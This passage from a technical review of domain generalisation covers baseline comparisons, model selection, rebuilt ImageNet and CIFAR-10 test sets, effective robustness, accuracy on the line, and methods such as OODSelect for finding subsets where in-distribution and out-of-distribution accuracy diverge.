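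In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) found much the same for tabular data. He tuned ERM and nine other methods with the DomainBed search budget on three tasks, two on ship power consumption and one on air temperature. A different method came first on each task, and none of the leads over ERM was distinguishable from noise.

### Selecting a model without target data

WILDS uses a fourth selection rule, which picks the model that does best on a set of domains found in neither the training set nor the test set. For iWildCam, the training, validation and test pictures all come from different cameras. Koh and colleagues found that this rule gave equal or better results on the test domains than validation on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed validation on unseen domains had done worse. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. iWildCam has 323 cameras, so performance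 on a few dozen of them is a good guide to performance on the rest, while in DomainBed a model's success on cartoons is weak evidence that it will succeed on sketches.

A method chosen on a shifted validation set can still do worse than ERM on the test set. On real ship data, Kolesnikov found that IB-ERM had the lowest average error of the ten methods on the shifted validation set, 610 kilowatts against 628 for ERM. On the shifted test set, IB-ERM's error was 1,653 kilowatts and ERM's was 1,576.

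During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule based only on training domains can always find the checkpoint that is most accurate on the target domain, for much the same reason that no training method works under every shift.

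Liu and colleagues' own rule keeps the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then picks the one whose stated probabilities best fit the validation data. The accuracy limit is necessary because when they selected on calibration alone, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, they got the untrained model in about 95% of runs on Office-Home, and that model was right about 2% of the time. Over 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, the full rule slightly improved the probabilities on the target. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so it may not have changed at all. They had fixed the half-point limit beforehand on another dataset without looking at target results, but had not fixed how to combine their two measures of probability quality, and they call comparisons between ways of doing so exploratory.

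### Copied and rerun baselines

Rerunning every competing method takes a lot of computation, so researchers are tempted to copy scores from a shared testbed. Copying them is reasonable if the new experiments closely follow the testbed's procedure, but papers from 2026 show how hard it is to judge whether they do.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) shows copied and rerun scores side by side, which few papers do. Its results for Terra Incognita, in per cent, appear below with those from the July 2020 version of DomainBed.

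| Source of the scores | ERM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, July 2020 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| DomainBed scores that Chen and Seghouane copied | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Reruns by Chen and Seghouane | 49.0 | 41.6 |

CORAL leads ERM by 1.5 points in the copied scores but trails it by 7.4 in the reruns. The reruns are not necessarily the better guide to CORAL's performance, because Chen and Seghouane describe one training configuration shared by all methods rather than a separate search for each, and it may not have suited CORAL. Even so, a new method that scored 47% would beat only ERM on the copied scores and only CORAL on the reruns. Copying can also introduce mistakes. Chen and Seghouane's copied and rerun rows for a method called ARM are identical on two datasets, including the standard errors, which separate experiments would almost never produce.

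Their summary table rightly uses only reruns. It shows their new method averaging 69.5% over four datasets and ERM averaging 68.7%. However, they had tried 24 versions of the method, and 69.5% is the highest of the 24 averages on those same datasets, so they appear to have chosen this version by its test accuracy. The 24 scores average 68.8%, almost the same as ERM, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If all the versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, we would expect the best to reach about 69.4%. With a newer and larger network the method reached 76.6%, but the table has no ERM result for that network, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the method.

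Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, report 73.0% for their method on the same four datasets, against 68.9% for ERM. Their ERM scores match the copied DomainBed scores on every dataset. They evidently ran ERM themselves, since they report its training time and memory use, but the accuracy listed beside those figures is also 68.9%. The gain of 4.1 points may well be real, because Chen and Seghouane's rerun of ERM came within 0.2 points of the copied average. Scores on single datasets are less stable. On VLCS, a combination of four older photo collections, the same rerun was three points below the copied score, which Yeom and colleagues use as the starting point when they measure what each part of their method adds.

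### Methods that have beaten ERM under equal rules

The best evidence for specialised methods comes from models that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods for such models on six datasets. They tried each method with its default configuration and ten random ones, selected the best using validation data from the training domains, and reran it with two more random seeds. In total, they trained 7,402 networks.

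Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gains on the other tasks. On kitchen videos with sound, the best method reached 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. MOOSA, a method that trains the network on additional tasks such as predicting one signal's features from another's, reached 78.2% in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions, compared with 69.9% for ERM. In all ten comparisons that used several training domains, MOOSA's average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ERM's, and two other methods also beat ERM in all ten. Eight of the ten reuse two video datasets with different combinations of signals, and the main tables give no standard errors, but leads this consistent are hard to attribute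 to luck.

The rankings changed a great deal between tasks. The best method on the kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, below ERM, so a developer can't assume the winner of one benchmark will help elsewhere. The methods also have plenty of room to improve, since a model trained on the target condition diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly.

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, is another candidate baseline. It scores an average of 72.0% on the four datasets in Chen and Seghouane's detailed tables, three points above the copied ERM score. They took SWAD's figures from its own paper rather than rerunning it, so their comparison can't show conclusively whether it outperforms ERM.

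### Reading a results table

A reader should first check who ran the ERM baseline, on which network and with how many hyperparameter trials. If the authors copied its score from another paper, they should have rerun at least one baseline and come close to the copied score. The same model selection rule should apply to every method, and any result obtained using target labels belongs in a separate table.

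Standard errors should come from repeating the whole procedure, including the search for settings, because rerunning one chosen setting with new random seeds leaves out the variation from the search. The reader can also count the methods and versions compared on the test data. With ten of them, chance alone would give the best one a lead of about one and a half standard errors. It also helps to look at each dataset separately, since a large gain on one can raise the average. Under oracle selection, IRM's 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST added 1.7 points to its mean over seven datasets.

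## Measuring robustness separately from ordinary accuracy

A method that beats ERM under equal rules may just make fewer mistakes on familiar and unfamiliar data alike. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the method made the model less sensitive to a shift. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how much accuracy on a shifted test set usually rises when ordinary accuracy rises. They first measured this precisely while checking for overfitting to old test sets.

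### Two rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years. Two of the most popular are from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many researchers had tuned their models on the test images, so the best model's score could be partly due to luck, and much of the reported progress might not have been real.

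In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection its makers had used and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a named class. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, and called the resulting 10,000-image set ImageNetV2.

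Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of them.

| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
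| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a straight line predicted the new scores well. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was about 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 points. A model that was one point better on the old images was therefore more than one point better on the new ones.

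Overfitting does not easily explain this pattern. The later, more accurate models followed more years of tuning on the old test images, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy on new images, but they lost the least. Chance in the selection of the new ImageNet images could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from some difference between the old and new images. They could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, because a uniform drop would not change the line or the ranking.

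The choice of pictures greatly affected accuracy. When Recht and colleagues used the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower than on the original with pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower with the matched pictures. All three sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had checked their labels by hand.

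The matching also had a flaw, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) describe in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each candidate picture, so a doubtful picture could get a high selection frequency by luck. This was more likely for Flickr pictures, because the Flickr pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did. The Flickr pictures chosen therefore tended to have lower true frequencies than the ImageNet pictures they were matched with. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

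Harder images seem to explain most of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 as well. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) scored each image by how uncertain a group of networks' predictions were. The shifted test sets contained more images with uncertain predictions, and these accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

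### How much harm a reused test set does

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the effect of tuning on test data by training 36,000 models on two image and three language benchmarks. For each architecture, they made 30 random splits of the data and tried 30 hyperparameter settings on each. For each split, they picked one of the 30 models by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, though often by less than other sources of noise. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but it is still unfair to compare a model tuned that way with one tuned on validation data.

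These results don't justify choosing a model by its accuracy on the target domain. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data from one source, so the test labels could give information only about chance differences between the two samples. In domain generalisation, target labels also give information about the shift, which is why oracle selection helped IRM so much on Colored MNIST.

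The findings may not extend to leaderboards with many scores either. A common explanation for the mild effects, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers react mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about the test images. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that a benchmark with several criteria has many possible records. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case.

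Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combining the rules according to the leaderboard's feedback. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 49% of trials. That average rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect as this deliberate attack.

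### Effective robustness

Since ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on a shifted test set so well, a researcher can subtract the prediction and see what is left. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β is the prediction from a line fitted to ordinary models, meaning models whose developers did nothing special to make them robust.

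In an invented example, model A scores 75% on the ID test and 60% on the shifted test, and model B scores 85% and 72%. The line predicts shifted scores of 60% for A and 73% for B. B scores 12 points higher than A on the shifted test, so it is the better choice for someone who faces that shift. But its effective robustness is −1, because an ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy would score one point higher on the shifted test. Comparing the drops between the tests makes B look more robust than A, because B loses 13 points and A loses 15, but the line predicts a loss of only 12 for a model as accurate as B.

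The line is usually straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%, which suits the fact that the last few points are hard to gain. The line in the example is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.42

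For A, 0.67 − 0.42 = 0.25, which corresponds to 60%. For B, 1.04 − 0.42 = 0.62, or 73%. A model with 95% ID accuracy should reach 89%. The expected drop shrinks from 15 points to 12 and then to 6, without any model being more robust than the line predicts. (Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which has a similar shape.)

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose the difficulty τ of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Its average accuracy over the test set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), so its probit accuracy is

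(s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

Probit accuracy rises linearly with skill on any test set, so models' probit accuracies on two test sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. If the second set is harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the line has a slope of 1 and sits lower, as in the invented example. Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. It assumes that each model has the same skill on both test sets, which rules out a model that copes unusually well with the new images.

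An intervention can increase effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Suppose a model lies on the invented line, with 85% ID and 73% OOD accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes, and its developer makes it guess at random half the time. Its accuracies fall to about 42.5% and 36.5%. The line predicts only 27% OOD accuracy for a model with 42.5% ID accuracy, so random guessing has added more than nine points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention, which here is about −36.5 points. They count an intervention as useful only if both measures are positive.

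### Synthetic and natural shifts

A synthetic shift is made by altering existing data, for example by adding blur, while a natural shift comes from collecting new data. Synthetic shifts are easy to make, so most robustness research before 2020 used them. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carried over to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with some robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

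The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather, altered artistic style and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to mislead the model. The natural conditions included ImageNetV2, frames from videos, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. The researchers chose test sets that people had checked closely. They noted that people classify ImageNetV2 about as accurately as the original images, so a perfect classifier should lose little accuracy on it.

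Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Several models did far better on corrupted images than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but no better than predicted on new photographs. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. However, ImageNetV2 may be a harsh test of methods aimed at synthetic shifts. If Engstrom and colleagues are right that most of the accuracy drop comes from pictures that match their labels less clearly, training on blur and noise could do little to reduce it.

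Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made models' predictions change less between frames on one of the video test sets, where a model had to classify the worst frame among a group of near-identical neighbours. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5. They were less accurate to begin with, so ordinary models still got more of the worst frames right.

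The only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the line predicting accuracy on the new test from ordinary accuracy, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. One network trained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 points above the line, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same collection scored 0.23 points below the line. Quantity alone does not seem to produce these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy changed on both tests but the models stayed on the line.

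Synthetic training did carry over to one natural shift, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7, so it did better by both measures. Augmentation that distorts textures and colours may be closer to what a painter does to an object than to the difference between two batches of photographs.

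Recent methods show the same contrast. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the unlabelled images it receives in use. With a ResNet-50, the best of nine methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 46.0%, but none improved on the unadapted model's 63.2% on ImageNetV2. A paper that reported only ImageNet-R could truthfully claim a gain of nearly ten points under a natural shift, while omitting the lack of improvement on ImageNetV2.

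The way researchers choose test images can also exaggerate progress. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A, because many of the selected images were hard for ResNet-50 but are easy for later models.

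### Accuracy on the line

Results on ImageNet and related datasets might not hold on others, so in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line on the probit scale, a pattern they called accuracy on the line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

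| Training data | Shifted test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
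| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | New hospital | no clear line |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating ordinary accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy, but rarely off it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images stayed on the same line as the others, but higher up. On camera-trap pictures, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

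The relation failed worst on the tissue slides. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A different split of the camera-trap data also gave a weaker relation. For the noisy images, Miller and colleagues identified a likely cause. Their theory predicts a linear relation when the new data vary in the same directions as the old data, but ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions. When they used noise that varied in the same directions as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

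### The case for relying on ordinary progress

These results support the view that researchers should improve ordinary accuracy and let robustness follow. Wherever the line was clear, more accurate models did better on the shifted data, whether the improvement came from a new architecture, better settings or more data from the same source. On the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, the accuracy gap between the old and new data even narrowed as models improved. Methods aimed at robustness seldom rose above the line, just as alternatives to ERM seldom beat it in DomainBed and WILDS. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image. Larger models lost less accuracy, but size no longer helped once the analysis removed the effect of ID accuracy. In one family of models, the remaining correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36.

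The position also fits what users want, which is correct answers. Model B makes 12 fewer mistakes than model A on every hundred shifted images, regardless of effective robustness. The position would also let developers select a model without target labels, by taking the one with the highest ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues observe that when ID and shifted accuracy fall on a line for one shift from a dataset, they often do for related shifts too. A developer who has seen the line hold at several new sites therefore has some reason to expect it at the next.

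But the developer has to know that the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy will hold, and ID accuracy can't show that. Someone who chose a tissue classifier for its 95% ID accuracy could have ended up with one that does no better than chance at the new hospital. Partly for this reason, Miller and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should work only on ID accuracy. Papers that describe cases where the relation reverses include *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

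A high R² is also of limited use for choosing between two good models. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy. A line across such a wide range can fit almost perfectly and still be off by about a percentage point for the best models, which may differ from each other by less than that. PNASNet, the best model on the original images, came third on the new ones. Even when the line accurately predicts how much accuracy a model will lose, that loss may be unacceptably large.

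### Models with different training data

Measuring effective robustness requires an ID test, which is simple to choose when all the models have the same training data. When their training data differs, the choice of ID test can change which models appear more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was a test set held back from YFCC. Models tend to do worse on an ID test that doesn't match their own training data, so the line predicts too low a score for them on the shifted test and their actual score makes them look more robust.

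Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both ID tests and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on ID test 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on ID test 2) + b

They applied this to four shifted versions of ImageNet. When measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, effective robustness averaged 2.6 points for the YFCC models and 6.0 for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images from the web. When measured against two in-distribution tests, the averages fell to 0.8 and 0.0. This result is relevant to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images whose accuracy on shifted data had been far higher than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

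Part of the improvement in fit is automatic, because a second predictor can't make a regression fit its own data worse, and these models were among those used to fit the plane. Models that Shi and colleagues downloaded afterwards and did not use in the fitting provide better evidence. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, however, the same models were still 7.5 points above the plane.

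Web-trained models can still be useful when their effective robustness on this measure is zero. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models were on average about 16 points better than the ImageNet models at recognising sketches, so they are the better choice for that task. But with the plane as the baseline, the results no longer support the claim that the training method made them more robust than their accuracy on both kinds of familiar data would predict.

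To use the measure, a researcher must know each model's training data and be able to build a test set from it. The developers of many large pretrained models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't choose the right in-distribution tests. Outsiders can still report ordinary and shifted accuracy together, as Miller and colleagues recommend, but a model's height above the ImageNet line may then be due to either a more robust training method or different training data.

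## Looking beneath the average

Effective robustness compares two averages, one over an ID test and one over a shifted test. A model can do reasonably well on both and still fail on one kind of case. In the satellite task in WILDS, a model assigns each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". Koh and colleagues trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and used images from 2016 to 2018 for the shifted test, with the same five world regions in both periods. In a talk about WILDS, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, they report that a model was right on 55.7% of the images from the Americas but only 32.3% of those from Africa.

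Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of cases where it does worst:

worst-group accuracy of f = min over groups g of (accuracy of f in group g)

Here the groups are the five regions and Africa came last, so the model's worst-group accuracy is 32.3%.

Average and worst-group accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in a large group that makes up 95% of cases, and 30% of the time in a small group that makes up the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 87%. A new version is right 92% of the time in the large group and 10% in the small one. Average accuracy rises to 87.9%, although the small group gets only a third as many correct answers as before.

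A shortage of training images probably explains part of the gap between regions, since Africa and Oceania have far fewer than the others. But it can't be the only reason, because Miller and colleagues found that their models, too, generally did worst on Africa, although Oceania has even fewer images.

Worst-group accuracy has two practical weaknesses. First, estimates for small groups are noisy. With 100 cases and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Second, testers have to choose the groups beforehand and know which group each case belongs to. GroupDRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, has the same requirement. If the failures depend on something else, such as the weather in a picture, accuracy by region may not reveal them.

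### Models that gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy

If accuracy on the line always held, developers could choose a model by its ID accuracy alone. Teney and colleagues looked for cases where doing so would be a mistake. They began with Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which models with equal ID accuracy had performed so differently at a new hospital.

The researchers took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained from different random starting points. In each network they retrained only the last layer, using ten random seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on slides from the training hospitals usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The length of training accounted for most of this pattern, and the seeds made little difference.

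These models differed only slightly in ID accuracy, so the pattern was hard to see. To get more varied models, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that trains 24 at once and penalises them for responding to the same features. In several of the ten networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. A developer who kept choosing the model with the higher ID accuracy would have rejected the model that worked best at the new hospital.

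Teney and colleagues used their data to show how earlier studies could have missed this. The ten networks differ widely in overall OOD accuracy. When the researchers plotted all ten together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, and the falling pattern within each network disappeared. Training-domain validation, which DomainBed uses, has a similar effect. It discards models with less than the best ID accuracy before anyone sees how they do on the new domain, so researchers can't discover that some of the discarded models were better there.

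This result is compatible with what Miller and colleagues found on other datasets. They plotted models across a wide range of accuracy, whereas Teney and colleagues compared versions of one network near the top of the range, where developers usually make their final choice. The relation can be positive across the whole range but negative among the last few candidates.

They also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the link between bird and background from training to test, so an inverse pattern there is unsurprising. Another contains abstracts of scientific papers, which a language model must sort into 172 subject categories. The test abstracts come from a different period than the training abstracts. This dataset is better evidence because nobody designed it to mislead a model.

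The trade-off is not a fixed property of a task. On Camelyon17, other researchers have used additional knowledge about the slides to build models that beat Teney and colleagues' best results at both the old and new hospitals. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are. They advise tracking performance on several distributions instead of relying on a single measure. This helps only if one of those distributions resembles the deployment data, because ID results don't show where OOD accuracy starts to fall.

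### What a test needs in order to expose a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shifted test can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from Salaudeen's group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says more plainly that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Otherwise, a model that uses the spurious feature keeps its advantage and looks robust.

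An invented example shows how weak the correlation must become. Two features each equal +1 or −1 according to the label, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first feature is equally strong everywhere, but the second is spurious and its strength changes on the shifted test. One model uses only the first feature, and the other adds the two together. If the second feature has strength r on the shifted test, the second model's accuracy there is Φ((1 + r)/√2). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

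| Strength of the spurious feature on the shifted test | Model that uses both features | Model that uses only the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The model that uses both features does better until the spurious feature has lost almost 60% of its strength. A researcher whose test halves the correlation would conclude that using the spurious feature is harmless, or even that it makes the model more robust.

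The example can also produce the rise and fall that Teney and colleagues saw. At strength 0.5, a model that gives the spurious feature half the weight of the stable one gets 86.8% on the shifted test, better than either model in the table. As the weight on the spurious feature grows from zero to one, ID accuracy rises steadily from 84.1% to 92.1%, but OOD accuracy peaks halfway and then drops.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* includes a regression experiment with a similar result. A model that used every feature did better than a model that used only the causal feature when the other features kept their relation to the outcome, but did worse when that relation changed sign.

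A test on medical images from a new hospital can easily miss a model's reliance on a misleading correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital, with a different scanner and different patients, would not expose the problem if treated patients there had chest tubes just as often, because the correlation would still hold.

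Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. According to their theory, that pattern disappears when a shift meets their conditions, so they concluded that these datasets are probably "misspecified" for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. This would help explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them, since a method gains nothing by ignoring spurious features that still help on the test. The few datasets that passed the audit could be better for comparing such methods. For building future datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that change a real-world correlation, such as a pandemic.

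Research on question answering supports the central point without relying on their theory. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) took shortcuts already documented in question-answering models and tested how well OOD datasets revealed a model's reliance on them. The datasets varied greatly in how well they did so, and some were less informative than a simple ID evaluation. This was partly because the OOD datasets shared shortcuts with the training data.

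If the audit is right, specialised methods should beat ERM on tests where a correlation actually breaks. They did so on *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark with deliberate spurious correlations, where ERM came last, 7.3 points behind the best method on average, with the same careful tuning as in DomainBed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and found that specialised methods beat ERM by a significant amount only when the correlation was extreme. In those extreme cases, ERM did worse than chance after the correlation flipped, but the specialised methods were also far less accurate than a model that ignored the correlation. Their advantage over ERM in such cases is real, but much of it comes from how badly ERM does.

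A test with accuracy on the line is still the relevant one if the correlations at the new site will resemble those in training. A test without the pattern, meanwhile, may not be a good test for shortcuts. The line also broke when Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, which they traced to the form of the noise. Anyone who selects benchmarks by the absence of a line, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, should therefore also check what changed between the training and test data.

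### Searching for hidden subsets

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding these examples without information about groups.

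1. Train many varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with more than 35 architectures.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. The result is a large grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each example.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy across the models.
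4. Check the correlation on models that took no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ (S − Σ sⱼ)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ controls how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as an inverse relation and anything between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

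The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the OOD test was a fifth collection, from a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. In the full results in the paper's appendix, it is −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for one of 50,000, so either way the relation is clearly inverse on most of the images. On TerraIncognita, with one camera as the OOD domain, the correlation fell from 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures to −0.77 on a selected 1,000.

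The table uses the appendix figures. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models have much less influence on it.

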